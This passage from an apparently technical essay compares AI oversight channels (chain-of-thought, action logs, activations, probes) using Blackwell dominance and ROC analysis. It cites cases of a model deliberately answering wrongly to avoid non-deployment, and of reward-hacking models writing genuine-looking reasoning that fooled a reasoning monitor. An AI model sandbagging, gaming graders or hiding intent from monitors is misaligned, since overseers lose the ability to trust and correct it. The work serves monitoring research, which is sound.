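### When the state is an intention or a future act

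Overseers often want to know things that are not properties of the output. Guan and colleagues list several, including whether some influence changed the agent's behavior, whether the agent knows it is being evaluated, and whether it has adverse goals that haven't shown up in its behavior yet. One of their tests gives a model a cybersecurity question and warns it that it won't be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. A wrong answer may be deliberate or an honest mistake, and the prompt and output are identical in both cases. They therefore can't determine the state, and the last arrow in the diagram no longer applies. In one run, the model's reasoning showed it deciding to choose a wrong option.

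Suppose a model always answers wrongly when it fails on purpose, and answers wrongly 30% of the time when it makes an honest attempt. Suppose also that its reasoning admits the plan in 60% of deliberate failures and never in an honest attempt. An admission then proves that the failure was deliberate, and a correct answer proves that the attempt was honest. Any attempt to simulate one channel's conclusive observation from the other channel would sometimes produce it in the wrong state, so the two channels are incomparable.

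Under a different assumption the original ranking turns around. Suppose the intention affects the written reasoning, and affects the output only through that reasoning. Then

$$P(o \mid \text{intention}, x) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{intention}, x)\, P(o \mid z, x)$$

and the output is a garbling of the reasoning with respect to the intention. The garbling is the model's own rule for turning reasoning into an answer, and the assumption requires this rule to be the same whether or not the model intends harm.

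That is hard to guarantee when the two possibilities are two differently trained models. In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, the grader for a set of math problems accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. Models trained only to satisfy the grader learned to write genuine-looking reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then give an answer that exploited the loophole. By the end of training, a monitor that read the reasoning judged only about 32% of runs correctly. An honest model could write much the same reasoning and give a different answer, so in such cases the answer contains information about the model that the reasoning lacks.

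When the state of interest is whether the model will misbehave later, neither the reasoning nor the action log has to dominate the other. Today's output may be harmless in every run. The reasoning might mention a plan to wait or omit it, and today's actions might include a preparatory step that the reasoning never mentions. Anwar and colleagues themselves consider it unclear whether their diagram applies when the aim is to monitor properties of the computation or of the model itself, such as situational awareness (the model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

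### The full record of activations and a single probe

To cover activations, Anwar and colleagues split the reasoning into the written text, *Z*<sub>T</sub>, and the internal computation that accompanies it, *Z*<sub>L</sub>. Their second bound compares an overseer who has both with one who has only the text:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}_{\text{activations and text}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{text}} \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z_L \mid X, Z_T)}$$

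The lower limit doesn't depend on the choice of state, because an overseer with both records can ignore the activations. The full record of activations and text therefore dominates the text alone, whether the state is intentions, future behavior or harm in the output.

The activations may be enough without the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in transformers, the standard architecture for language models, different input texts lead to different activations. They found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. A model's chain-of-thought becomes part of its input as it is generated, so someone with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could in principle reconstruct the chain-of-thought from the activations.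 *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) restates the theorem as holding almost surely, meaning with probability one over the model's random starting weights, and cautions that the proof uses real numbers, whereas activations in practice have finite precision.

Computing activations from text is easier than recovering text from activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes how running the text through the model once produces the activations at every position. For an overseer with the weights and unlimited computing power, the activations are therefore also a garbling of the text. Each record can be computed from the other, and the mutual information in the second bound is zero. Recorded activations can give an outside auditor without the weights additional information, because they depend on which model is running. A developer with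 the weights gains from recorded activations only because its computing power and understanding are limited.

A probe's score is a garbling of the activations it reads, often those of a single layer, but it need not dominate the text. A score stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, far fewer than the number of paragraphs a model could write, so many texts must share a score. If some of those texts openly describe sabotage and others don't, the probe has lost a distinction that is present in the text. *What Lies Beyond Perception* draws a related conclusion about negative results. The model must represent two inputs differently if their probe scores differ, but it may also do so when the scores are the same, because the probe may have merged the two representations.

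Empirical comparisons are mixed, as one would expect if neither channel dominates. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes have matched or beaten text monitors at several tasks, including detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. But access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent that audited models for hidden problems. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that such access helps less than researchers hoped when the transcript already determines the answer.

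The same review describes a more useful way to evaluate a probe, which Parrack and colleagues introduced as the "black-to-white boost". They measure how much better a monitor performs when it sees the probe's scores in addition to the text. This compares two channels together with one of them alone, so for an ideal monitor the boost can't be negative. Its size depends on whether the probe separates cases that the text doesn't distinguish, and a probe may do that even if it performs worse than the text when used alone.

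The table lists which rankings follow without test data. A "no" means only that the ranking isn't guaranteed, and measurements might still establish it for a particular pair.

| First channel | Second channel | State | Must the first dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log and chain-of-thought | Either one alone | Any | Yes |
| Full log | Its last hundred lines | Any | Yes |
| Chain-of-thought | Summary made from it alone by another model | Any | Yes |
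| Chain-of-thought | Agent's answer to a follow-up question | Agent has a tendency to cheat | No |
| Prompt and full output | Prompt and chain-of-thought | Output is harmful | Yes, in Anwar and colleagues' model |
| Prompt and incomplete action log | Prompt and chain-of-thought | Output is harmful | No |
| Prompt and full output | Prompt and chain-of-thought | Model intends harm, or will misbehave later | No |
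| Prompt and chain-of-thought | Prompt and full output | Model intends harm | Only if the intention affects the output solely through the text |
| Full activations and text | Text | Any | Yes |
| Activations of one layer | Score of a probe that reads only that layer | Any | Yes |
| Score of one probe | Text | Harmful output, intention or later misbehavior | No |

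## Detecting one kind of misbehavior: error-rate curves and channels that cannot be ranked

When no program produces one channel from the other, the overseer usually has to compare their error rates. This is simplest with only two states, *benign* and *misbehaving*, and exactly known rates. A graph then shows whether one channel dominates the other. If neither does, an overseer choosing between stopping and allowing can use a single number to decide which channel to prefer.

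### The best detection rate at each false-alarm rate

An overseer who can stop or allow a run can use the same channel in many ways, each with its own false-alarm rate and detection rate. The channel's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve gives the highest detection rate the overseer can reach at each false-alarm rate.

With monitor A, an overseer who stops nothing has a false-alarm rate and a detection rate of 0%. Stopping only the flagged runs gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 50%, and stopping everything gives 100% for both. The overseer can also reach points on the straight lines between these three by randomizing, for instance by stopping all flagged runs and a random tenth of the others. A's curve therefore climbs almost vertically to 50% detection, then rises slowly to the top right corner. C's curve starts less steeply but climbs further, to 90% detection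 at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and is nearly flat after that. The slope of each straight segment is the likelihood ratio of one observation, for example 50 for a flag from A and 4.5 for a flag from C.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A detects 50% of the misbehaving runs and C detects 4.5%. At 20%, C detects 90% and A about 60%. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 12.4%, where both monitors detect about 56%.

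Many real monitors return a suspicion score instead of a flag, and developers draw a curve by varying the score above which a run is flagged. That curve can lie below the best one the channel allows. Reid and Williamson (2009) explain in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the highest curve comes from ranking observations by their likelihood ratio. Suppose a monitor rates misbehaving runs low, medium or high with probabilities 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and benign runs with probabilities 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, because harmless security tests often look alarming. Flagging only the "high" runs detects 20% of misbehavior at a false-alarm rate of 15%. But a "medium" rating is ten times as likely for a misbehaving run as for a benign one, while a "high" rating is only about 1.3 times as likely. An overseer who flags every "medium" run and a random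 two-thirds of the "high" runs detects 63% of misbehavior at the same false-alarm rate. Two published curves may therefore differ because of how the developers ordered the scores, even if the underlying channels are equally good.

### Why a higher curve means dominance

*Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures* (Goela and Raginsky, 2018) states the criterion for communication channels that carry a single bit, which are mathematically equivalent to a monitor with two states. Each channel has a region containing every pair of rates that some rule can achieve, including wasteful rules. One channel dominates another exactly when its region contains the other's. The region is the whole square for a perfect channel and only the diagonal, where both rates are equal, for a useless one. The upper edge of the region is the ROC curve, and the lower edge is the same curve rotated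 by half a turn, because the overseer can always swap "stop" and "allow". Comparing the upper edges is therefore enough.

One direction of the proof follows from the imitation argument. If the first channel dominates the second, every pair of error rates available with the second is also available with the first, so the first channel's curve is at least as high.

For the other direction, suppose the first channel's curve is at least as high everywhere. An overseer choosing between stopping and allowing cares only about the two error rates. For any rule it could use with the second channel, there is a rule for the first with the same false-alarm rate and at least as high a detection rate, so the overseer does at least as well with the first channel.

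That covers problems with two actions, but dominance requires the same for any number of actions. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, closes the gap by splitting larger problems into two-action ones. Suppose the overseer can also send a run to a reviewer, at a loss of 0.2 in either state, while stopping a benign run still loses 1 and allowing a misbehaving one loses 50. As the posterior probability of misbehavior *q* rises, the best action changes from allowing to reviewing at 0.4%, and from reviewing to stopping at 80%. If *u*(*a*, *q*) is the expected payoff of an action at that posterior, the payoff of the best action is

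$$\begin{aligned} v(q) = u(\text{allow}, q) &+ \max\{0,\; u(\text{review}, q) - u(\text{allow}, q)\} \\ &+ \max\{0,\; u(\text{stop}, q) - u(\text{review}, q)\} \end{aligned}$$

At *q* = 0.9, for example, allowing has a payoff of −45, reviewing improves on that by 44.8, and stopping improves on reviewing by another 0.1, for a total of −0.1. The first term has the same average for every channel because posteriors average to the prior. Each of the other terms is the payoff in a problem with two actions, so a channel that is at least as good in every two-action problem is also at least as good for the sum of these terms.

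The split works because, with two states, the posterior is a single number. As it rises, the overseer's best action changes in a fixed order, and no action becomes best again once another has replaced it. With three or more states there is no such order, and comparing signals on two-action problems is no longer enough to rank them.

The curves of channels with finitely many observations consist of straight pieces, so an overseer only has to check the corners. B's corner lies on A's curve, so any reduction in B's false-alarm rate would end A's dominance. C's corner is 30 percentage points above A's curve, and A's corner is 45 points above C's curve, so neither A nor C dominates the other.

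*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) points out that a channel with a higher curve ranks higher no matter how much worse one error is than the other. When the curves cross, as those of A and C do, the ranking depends on how much worse one error is.

### Which overseers should choose A, and which C

Let *p* be the prior probability of misbehavior, *M* the loss from a miss (allowing a misbehaving run) and *F* the loss from a false alarm (stopping a benign one). With a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the expected loss per run is

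$$p\,M\,(1-d) + (1-p)\,F\,f$$

Dividing by (1 − *p*)*F* changes the unit but not the order of the overseer's options, and leaves a scaled loss of

$$r\,(1-d) + f, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{M}{F}$$

The weighted cost ratio *r* is the prior odds of misbehavior multiplied by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The prior and the costs affect the choice only through *r*.

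Stopping the runs that A flags has a scaled loss of 0.5*r* + 0.01, and doing the same with C has a scaled loss of 0.1*r* + 0.2. Without a monitor, the overseer can allow everything, at a loss of *r*, or stop everything, at a loss of 1. Comparing these four expressions gives the ranges:

- A improves on both blanket policies when *r* is between 0.02 and 1.98.
- C improves on both when *r* is between about 0.22 and 8.
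- The two monitors are equally good at *r* = 0.475, where each has a loss of about 0.25.

An overseer that can have only one monitor should therefore choose A if *r* is between 0.02 and 0.475, and C if it is between 0.475 and 8. Outside these ranges, neither monitor has any value because neither changes the decision. Below 0.02, misbehavior is so rare or so harmless that a flag from either monitor would not justify stopping a run. Above 8, the overseer would stop a run even if C had cleared it.

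To apply these ranges, an overseer has to use its own prior to work out how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm at each boundary. The table shows these ratios.

| Prior probability of misbehavior | A becomes useful | C overtakes A | C stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 475 | 7,992 |
| 1% | 2 | 47 | 792 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 4.3 | 72 |

At a 1% prior, C becomes better than A once the loss from a miss is more than about 47 times the loss from a false alarm. The losses used in earlier examples, 50 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, are just above that ratio. The expected loss per run is about 0.26 with A and 0.25 with C, and A would be better if the loss from a miss were 45. With the original losses, if the overseer had overestimated the prior tenfold, the correct *r* would be about 0.05 instead of 0.51, and A would be clearly better. An overseer who doesn't know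 *r* precisely can still choose confidently if every value it considers plausible is on the same side of 0.475.

The ROC graph shows the same switch. Points with equal loss lie on a straight line with slope 1/*r*, and the overseer's best option is where the highest such line touches the curve. At *r* = 0.475 the slope is about 2.1, and a single line touches both A's corner and C's. The two curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 12.4%, which matters to an overseer with a fixed limit on false alarms, for instance because its reviewers can handle only so many. A detects more if the limit is below 12.4% of benign runs, and C detects more if it is above. The crossing does not affect the choice of an overseer who minimizes loss, because that overseer can always do at least as well at a corner.

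Reid and Williamson give formulas, which they credit to Torgersen, for converting a curve into losses and back. Written with *r*, where *D*(*f*) is the height of the ROC curve at a false-alarm rate *f* and *L*(*r*) is the lowest scaled loss the channel allows, they are

$$L(r) = \min_{f}\,\big[\, r\,(1 - D(f)) + f \,\big], \qquad D(f) = \inf_{r > 0}\,\Big[\, 1 + \frac{f - L(r)}{r} \,\Big]$$

The second formula holds because no rule can have a loss below *L*(*r*) at any *r*, which caps the detection rate at each false-alarm rate. For A at *f* = 0.01, any *r* between 0.02 and 1.98 gives a cap of 1 + (0.01 − 0.5*r* − 0.01)/*r* = 0.5, which is A's actual detection rate. One channel's curve is therefore at least as high as another's everywhere exactly when its lowest loss is no greater than the other's at every *r*. Describing a channel by its lowest loss at every *r* preserves the whole curve,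 but reducing it to one number discards information.

### What single scores hide

Benchmarks often reduce each monitor to a single number, most commonly AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, with equal weight. It is 0.745 for A and 0.85 for C. A has the higher detection rate only at false-alarm rates below 12.4%, but few overseers would accept a rate much higher than that. Averaged over false-alarm rates up to 5%, the detection rate is about 46% for A and about 11% for C.

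AUROC is also the probability that an overseer, given one misbehaving run and one benign run, correctly identifies the misbehaving one from the monitor's output, guessing if the output is the same for both. Real overseers rarely face this decision. For a monitor that only flags or stays silent, AUROC equals the average of the detection rate and the true-negative rate (the share of benign runs it doesn't flag). It therefore ranks two such monitors just as an overseer with *r* = 1 would. At a 1% prior, that overseer considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Reid and Williamson call the area "not a particularly intrinsic measure" and quote the statistician David Hand, who points out that it implies a weighting derived from the data.

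Guan and colleagues call the product of the detection rate and the true-negative rate g-mean², which is 0.495 for A and 0.72 for C. It is the probability that a monitor classifies both runs of such a pair correctly, with no credit for guessing. They rejected accuracy and F1 because both depend on how common misbehavior is. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. If 1% of test runs are misbehaving, F1 is 0.40 for A and 0.08 for C. If half of them are, it is 0.66 for A and 0.86 for C, so a tester could reverse the ranking just by adding more misbehaving runs. F1 can also be high for a monitor that flags everything if most test runs are misbehaving, whereas such a monitor's g-mean² is always zero.

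It makes sense to require a score that doesn't depend on the base rate when comparing how easy different models are to monitor. Such a score still implies a trade-off between misses and false alarms, which can be expressed as a value of *r*. Near A's error rates, g-mean² stays constant if an extra percentage point of false alarms brings about half a point of extra detection, a trade that would leave an overseer with *r* = 1.98 equally well off. Near C's error rates, the corresponding *r* is about 0.89. At a 1% prior, these values mean that a miss is about 196 times as bad as a false alarm near A and 88 times as bad near C. Because g-mean² ignores the prior, these ratios grow as misbehavior becomes rarer, and at a prior of 0.1% they are roughly ten times as high.

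Guan and colleagues note that their monitors often had a true-negative rate close to 1, so g-mean² was nearly the same as the detection rate. They add that the detection rate matters most in safety-critical uses, as long as false alarms are not too frequent. An overseer choosing between A and C has to decide whether a 20% false-alarm rate is too high.

Adding noise to a channel can also raise its g-mean². B has a g-mean² of 0.397. Also flagging a random sixth of the runs that B leaves unflagged raises the detection rate to 50%, lowers the true-negative rate to about 83%, and raises the score to 0.413. The noisier channel is a garbling of B, so it can't be worth more than B to anyone. To respect dominance, a tester has to score each channel at the point on its ROC curve where g-mean² is highest, because a higher curve can't have a lower maximum. A and C already reach their maximum when the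 overseer follows their flags, so their scores stay the same.

Mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the state, depends on the prior. It is higher for A at a 1% prior (0.0218 bits, versus 0.0163 for C) but higher for C at a 50% prior (0.397 bits, versus 0.279 for A). The order changes at a prior of about one in eight.

An overseer minimizing expected loss stops a run when the posterior probability of misbehavior exceeds *c* = *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the loss from stopping a harmless run and *M* is the loss from missing misbehavior. Reid and Williamson show that many scores for probability forecasts are weighted averages of the expected loss over all such thresholds, with *F* and *M* scaled to add up to 1. Squared error weights every threshold equally. Logarithmic loss, whose expected reduction is the mutual information, weights them by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which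 is largest near 0 and 1.

At a 1% prior, C is better for thresholds between 0.13% and about 2.1%, and A for thresholds between about 2.1% and 34%. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so A's much wider range gives it a large lead. The reduction in squared error equals the variance of the posteriors, which is more than five times as high for A as for C. Mutual information gives more weight to the low thresholds where C is better, so A's lead is smaller. At a 50% prior, C is better between about 11% and 68%, A is better between 68% and 98%, and C is ahead on both measures.

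If A dominates B, then A's AUROC, best g-mean² and mutual information are all at least as high as B's, provided the tester calculates them for the best use of each channel. A channel with a lower score therefore can't dominate one with a higher score, but a higher score doesn't establish dominance. For an incomparable pair such as A and C, the order depends on how the score weights different values of *r*, and changing the weights can reverse it.

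Monitors with equal scores can also differ in when they are useful. A monitor with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 50% has the same AUROC and g-mean² as A. It is useful only when *r* is between about 0.5 and 50, and most of that range is outside the range where A is useful.

Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, describe two systems that estimate the probability that a blood cell is cancerous. The first gives 50% in two thirds of cases, 0% in one sixth and 100% in one sixth. The second gives about 21% in half of cases and about 79% in the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that among cells given a certain probability, that proportion is cancerous, and their estimates have the same variance. But a clinician who intervenes when the probability exceeds 25% gets more value from the first system (0.292, compared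 with 0.269 from the second). At a threshold of 50%, the second is more valuable (0.144, compared with 0.083). Hegeman and colleagues conclude that without dominance "there is no context-free ranking."

Publishing a monitor's detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* takes only one more number than publishing a single score, and it lets each overseer calculate *r*(1 − *d*) + *f* with its own *r*. If the monitor returns suspicion scores instead of flags, the overseer needs the whole error-rate curve.

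## Several kinds of behavior and narrower sets of decisions

An ROC curve describes a channel completely only when there are two states. An overseer concerned with several kinds of misbehavior needs more than two. With more than two states, one channel can be better than another at distinguishing every pair of states and still not dominate it. The overseer can rank some of these pairs of channels by limiting the decisions it will use them for.

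### Better on every pair of states, worse in an audit

Liu gives an example with three states and two channels, P and Q, each with two possible observations. State 0 is honest work, and states 1 and 2 are two kinds of deviation. Suppose deviation 1 is sabotage, which takes extra commands, and deviation 2 is cheating on tests, which skips most of the work. Channel P shows whether the action log is short or long for its task, and channel Q does the same for the chain-of-thought. These labels are invented for illustration, but the probabilities are Liu's.

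| State | P: short | P: long | Q: short | Q: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, honest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, sabotage | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 2, cheating | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |

P dominates Q if any one of the three states is ruled out. To imitate Q on honest and sabotage runs, an overseer with P can report "short" with probability 2/3 after a short log and 1/3 after a long one. The probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9 for honest and cheating runs, and 38/45 and 13/45 for sabotage and cheating runs. But a garbling has to use the same probabilities in all three states, and no choice works for all of them. With 2/3 and 1/3, for example, the overseer would report "short" in 60% of cheating runs, compared with 73% under Q.

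By Blackwell's theorem, there must be a decision problem in which Q is worth more. In Liu's example, the agent is either honest or deviating in one of two ways, each with probability 1/3, and the overseer can continue the deployment or audit it. Continuing has utility 2 if the agent is honest and 0 otherwise. Auditing has utility 1 if the agent is deviating in either way and 0 otherwise. Without a channel, both actions have an expected utility of 2/3.

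Channel P doesn't improve on that. After a short log, continuing scores 2 × 1/2 = 1 and auditing scores 1/5 + 4/5 = 1, before multiplying by the prior of 1/3. After a long log, continuing again scores 1 and auditing scores 4/5 + 1/5 = 1. The overseer is indifferent in both cases, so P is worth (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. With Q, auditing scores 2/5 + 11/15 = 17/15 after short reasoning and 3/5 + 4/15 = 13/15 after long reasoning, while continuing scores 1 in both cases. The overseer audits only after short reasoning, so Q is worth (17/15 + 1)/3 = 32/45, or about 0.71.

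P is useless here because sabotage makes short logs rarer by the same amount that cheating makes them more common. Averaged over the two deviations, half of the logs are short, as in honest runs. When the overseer sees a short log, cheating becomes more likely than sabotage, but the probability that the agent is honest stays at 1/3. Q changes less under either deviation, but the two changes are unequal, so about 57% of deviating runs have short reasoning, compared with 50% of honest ones.

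Liu explains Q's advantage by splitting Q into two parts. Someone could produce Q by using P a third of the time and another channel the rest of the time, without recording which was used. The other channel shows "short" in half of honest runs, half of sabotage runs and 70% of cheating runs. Only cheating changes how often it shows "short", so sabotage can't cancel that change.

The example doesn't depend on the overseer being exactly indifferent under P. If continuing an honest run yields 2 + ε instead of 2, Q remains better by 2/45 − ε/6, as long as ε is below 4/15. P also doesn't come to dominate Q if the overseer observes several independent runs in the same state, no matter how many.

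It does depend on how common the two deviations are. If sabotage makes up a share *w* of deviating runs, the proportion of deviating runs with the observation "short" is

$$\text{P: } \; 0.8 - 0.6w \qquad\qquad \text{Q: } \; 0.733 - 0.333w$$

For honest runs the proportion is 0.5 with either channel, so the channel whose figure is further from 0.5 is better at separating honest runs from deviating ones. Q is better when sabotage makes up between 25% and 57% of deviations, and P is better otherwise. At 70%, Q's figure is also 0.5 for deviating runs, so it can't separate them from honest ones. An overseer that doesn't know the mix of deviations can't tell which channel to prefer for this decision, even if it knows every number in the table.

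A monitor that names the type of failure can run into a related problem. In another of Liu's examples, a monitor reports "type 1", "type 2" or "nothing specific". It recognizes type 1 failures 40% of the time and type 2 failures 80% of the time. When it doesn't recognize a failure, and in all honest runs, it reports at random, giving "nothing specific" with probability 10% and each type with probability 45%. A second monitor works the same way but recognizes type 1 failures only 39% of the time and type 2 failures only 10% of the time. The first monitor doesn't dominate the second, even though it is better at recognizing both types.

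To imitate the second monitor's poor recognition of type 2, the overseer has to relabel about half of the first monitor's "type 2" reports. This also removes about half of the "type 2" reports in honest runs, but the second monitor reports "type 2" in 45% of those runs. The overseer must therefore relabel other reports as "type 2" to make up the difference. There are too few "nothing specific" reports for this, and using "type 1" reports would worsen recognition of type 1 too much, because the second monitor recognizes it almost as well as the first does.

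### Merging kinds of misbehavior

A benchmark that reports one detection rate for all misbehavior merges several states into one. The *misbehaving* row of the channel's table is then an average of the rows for each kind of misbehavior, weighted by how common that kind is.

Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, point out that if a garbling turns one channel into another in every state, the same garbling still works after any change to the states that affects both channels alike. A channel that dominates on the full list therefore also dominates on every merged list, whatever the weights. The overseer can thus quickly rule out dominance on the full list by finding one merged list on which P doesn't dominate Q.

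The reverse inference fails, as the earlier example of sabotage and cheating on tests showed. Rauh and colleagues give a more surprising case, which can be illustrated with two monitors that never flag a benign run. One, the even monitor, flags two thirds of cheating runs and two thirds of sabotage runs. The other, the uneven monitor, flags all cheating runs but only a third of sabotage runs. If the two kinds of misbehavior are equally common, both monitors detect two thirds of all misbehavior, and their merged tables are identical.

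Suppose that 3/8 of runs are cheating, 3/8 are sabotage and 1/4 are benign. The overseer scores 1 for stopping sabotage and 1 for allowing a benign run. It scores 0 on cheating runs whatever it does, perhaps because another safeguard already deals with them. Its expected score is 3/8 × 2/3 + 1/4 = 1/2 with the even monitor and 3/8 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 3/8 with the uneven one.

Rauh and colleagues consider this paradoxical. The even monitor doesn't distinguish cheating from sabotage, so all its information about a run is about whether the run is misbehaving. The uneven monitor provides just as much information about that, so one might expect it to be at least as good for every decision. (Adding a little noise to the even monitor would make the uneven one strictly better on the merged list without changing the rest of the example.)

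I don't think there is much of a paradox, because the two comparisons cover different decisions. The overseer in the example gets a different payoff for stopping sabotage than for stopping cheating. Its decision problem therefore can't be expressed using the merged list, so a ranking on that list doesn't apply to it.

In the same example, suppose someone replaced each misbehaving run with a randomly chosen misbehaving run before the uneven monitor examined it. The monitor would then flag two thirds of both kinds, just like the even one. This shuffling increases the monitor's value to this overseer, even though it reduces the mutual information between the state and the flag from 0.66 to 0.31 bits. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because a garbling processes a channel's output, whereas the shuffling changes its input. An overseer could not shuffle a real record this way, so the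 example really compares two ways in which flags could depend on runs.

*Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) compares two channels on every two-state list an overseer can make by merging the states into two groups, with any weights on the states within each group. One channel dominates the other on all of these lists exactly when it is at least as good in every decision problem with two actions.

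The audit problem shows the connection most clearly. Auditing instead of continuing changes the payoff by −2 if the agent is honest and by +1 under either deviation. The signs of these changes divide the states into those where auditing is worse and those where it is better. Multiplying the sizes of the changes by the prior gives the weights within each group. For this decision, the overseer therefore faces a two-state problem in which the two deviations have equal weight, which is the merged list on which P is useless.

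### Decisions between two actions

Chen's result suggests a weaker ranking, which compares channels only on problems with two actions. It has a geometric form. An overseer choosing between auditing and continuing can follow any rule that assigns each observation *s* a probability *h*(*s*) of auditing. Each rule leads to a list of numbers, one per state, giving the probability of an audit in that state. The set of all lists attainable with channel *P* is

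$$Z(P) = \Big\{ \Big( \sum_s h(s)\, P(s \mid \theta) \Big)_{\theta} \;:\; 0 \le h(s) \le 1 \text{ for every } s \Big\}$$

Geometers call this shape a zonotope. One channel ranks above another in the zonotope order if its zonotope contains the other's. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) proves that this happens exactly when the first channel is at least as good as the second in every two-action problem. With two states, the zonotope is the region of attainable error rates, and its upper edge is the ROC curve. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2026) traces the order to Blackwell's 1953 paper and shows that it also ranks channels used to set incentives.

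Chen describes the same order through posteriors. After each observation, an overseer with two actions needs to know only whether the expected gain from choosing one over the other is positive. That gain is a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities. Chen's ranking, which uses the linear convex order, requires every weighted sum of the better channel's posteriors to be more spread out than the same sum for the other channel. Blackwell's condition is stricter because it compares the whole lists of posteriors at once.

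In the audit problem, the expected gain from auditing is 1 − 3*q*, where *q* is the posterior probability that the agent is honest. The gain is always 0 with P, but with Q it is about 0.08 after short reasoning and −0.10 after long reasoning. The gain varies more with Q than with P, so P doesn't rank above Q in this order either. This is expected because the audit problem has only two actions.

Bertschinger and Rauh give a more general reason. If Q has *k* possible observations, an overseer using Q never needs more than *k* actions, so a channel that is at least as good as Q in every problem with *k* actions dominates Q. If one monitor in an unranked pair has only two outputs, flag or no flag, restricting the overseer to two actions never makes the pair comparable, however many kinds of misbehavior there are.

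With more observations, the restriction can help. Suppose one of three AI agents is sabotaging a project, and the state is which one it is. The first channel identifies the saboteur 99% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The second never identifies the saboteur but clears one of the two innocent agents, chosen at random. Most people would prefer the first channel, but it doesn't dominate the second. Suppose the overseer has to give a sensitive task to one of the agents and loses 1 if it picks the saboteur. With the second channel, the overseer picks the cleared agent and never loses. With the first, it has to guess in 1% of cases, and with equal priors its expected loss is about 0.003. The first channel still wouldn't dominate the second if it identified the saboteur 99.99% of the time.

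Chen, who adapted this example from Bertschinger and Rauh's, shows that the first channel is at least as good in every two-action problem if it identifies the saboteur at least half the time. An overseer deciding whether to shut down one particular agent can then rely on that ranking. Chen also proves more generally that if a channel can't separate any two states with certainty, a channel that reveals the state often enough ranks above it in the two-action order.

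Xia explains that the two-action order can differ from Blackwell's only if an observation is redundant, meaning that its column in a channel's table is a weighted combination of the other columns. The first channel in the example has a redundant observation, because its column for "no information" is proportional to the sum of the columns that identify the three agents.

Chen shows that the two-action order also applies to problems with more actions whenever the best payoff can be written as a sum of best payoffs from two-action problems. This is possible whenever the actions can be arranged in a sequence so that, at every posterior, expected payoffs rise to a single peak and then fall.

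Allowing, reviewing and stopping a run usually fit this pattern, even with many kinds of misbehavior. Suppose a review loses 0.2 in every state and stopping a benign run loses 1. Stopping is then better than reviewing only if the probability of misbehavior is above 80%. If allowing any kind of misbehavior loses at least 0.25, the expected loss from allowing the run at such a probability is at least 0.2, so reviewing is never worse than both of the other actions. The choice among three agents doesn't fit the pattern, because whatever order the overseer puts them in, it may come to suspect the middle one, and then both of the others are better choices.

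### Ordered states and ordered responses

The audit problem mixes two kinds of misbehavior that affect P in opposite directions, but many decisions have a more regular structure. If the states are degrees of severity, for instance, a more serious problem calls for a stronger response. Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, proposed comparing channels only on monotone problems, in which states and actions are both ordered. In these problems, each state has a best action, which never moves down as the state moves up, and payoffs fall as the chosen action moves away from the best one.

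Lehmann's order applies to channels whose observations are also ordered and have monotone likelihood ratios. This means that the higher of any two observations becomes relatively more probable as the state rises. Take two such channels that return continuous scores, and let *F*<sub>P</sub>(*x* | θ) be the probability that P's score is at most *x* in state θ, with *F*<sub>Q</sub> defined in the same way. P ranks above Q if

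$$F_P^{-1}\big(F_Q(y \mid \theta) \,\big|\, \theta\big) \;\le\; F_P^{-1}\big(F_Q(y \mid \theta') \,\big|\, \theta'\big) \qquad \text{for all } \theta < \theta' \text{ and all } y$$

The expression on each side converts a score *y* from Q into the score from P that has the same share of runs at or below it in the given state. Suppose 90% of minor cases and 40% of serious cases score at or below a threshold on Q. On P, 90% of minor cases score at or below one threshold, and 40% of serious cases score at or below another. The formula requires the second threshold to be at least as high as the first. An overseer who flags scores above the first threshold on P therefore flags 10% of minor cases, as with Q, and at least 60% of serious ones.

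This amounts to comparing ROC curves for every pair of states, treating the lower state as *benign*. Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, credit Ian Jewitt with characterizing Lehmann's order through Blackwell comparisons on pairs of states. Since Liu's P dominates Q on every pair, P should pass Lehmann's test once the states are suitably ordered.

Both channels have monotone likelihood ratios if the behaviors are ordered 2, 0, 1 (cheating, honest, sabotage) and "long" is the higher observation. The ratio of long to short logs then rises from 1/4 to 1 to 4 with P, and from about 0.36 to 1 to 1.5 with Q.

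For channels with finitely many observations, Cheng and Kim use an equivalent version of Lehmann's condition. P ranks above Q if Q can be made from P with noise that may differ between states, provided that the noise pushes observations downward at least as strongly in higher states as in lower ones. In symbols, each state has its own table *K*<sub>θ</sub>, and for every observation *s* of P and every cutoff *c*,

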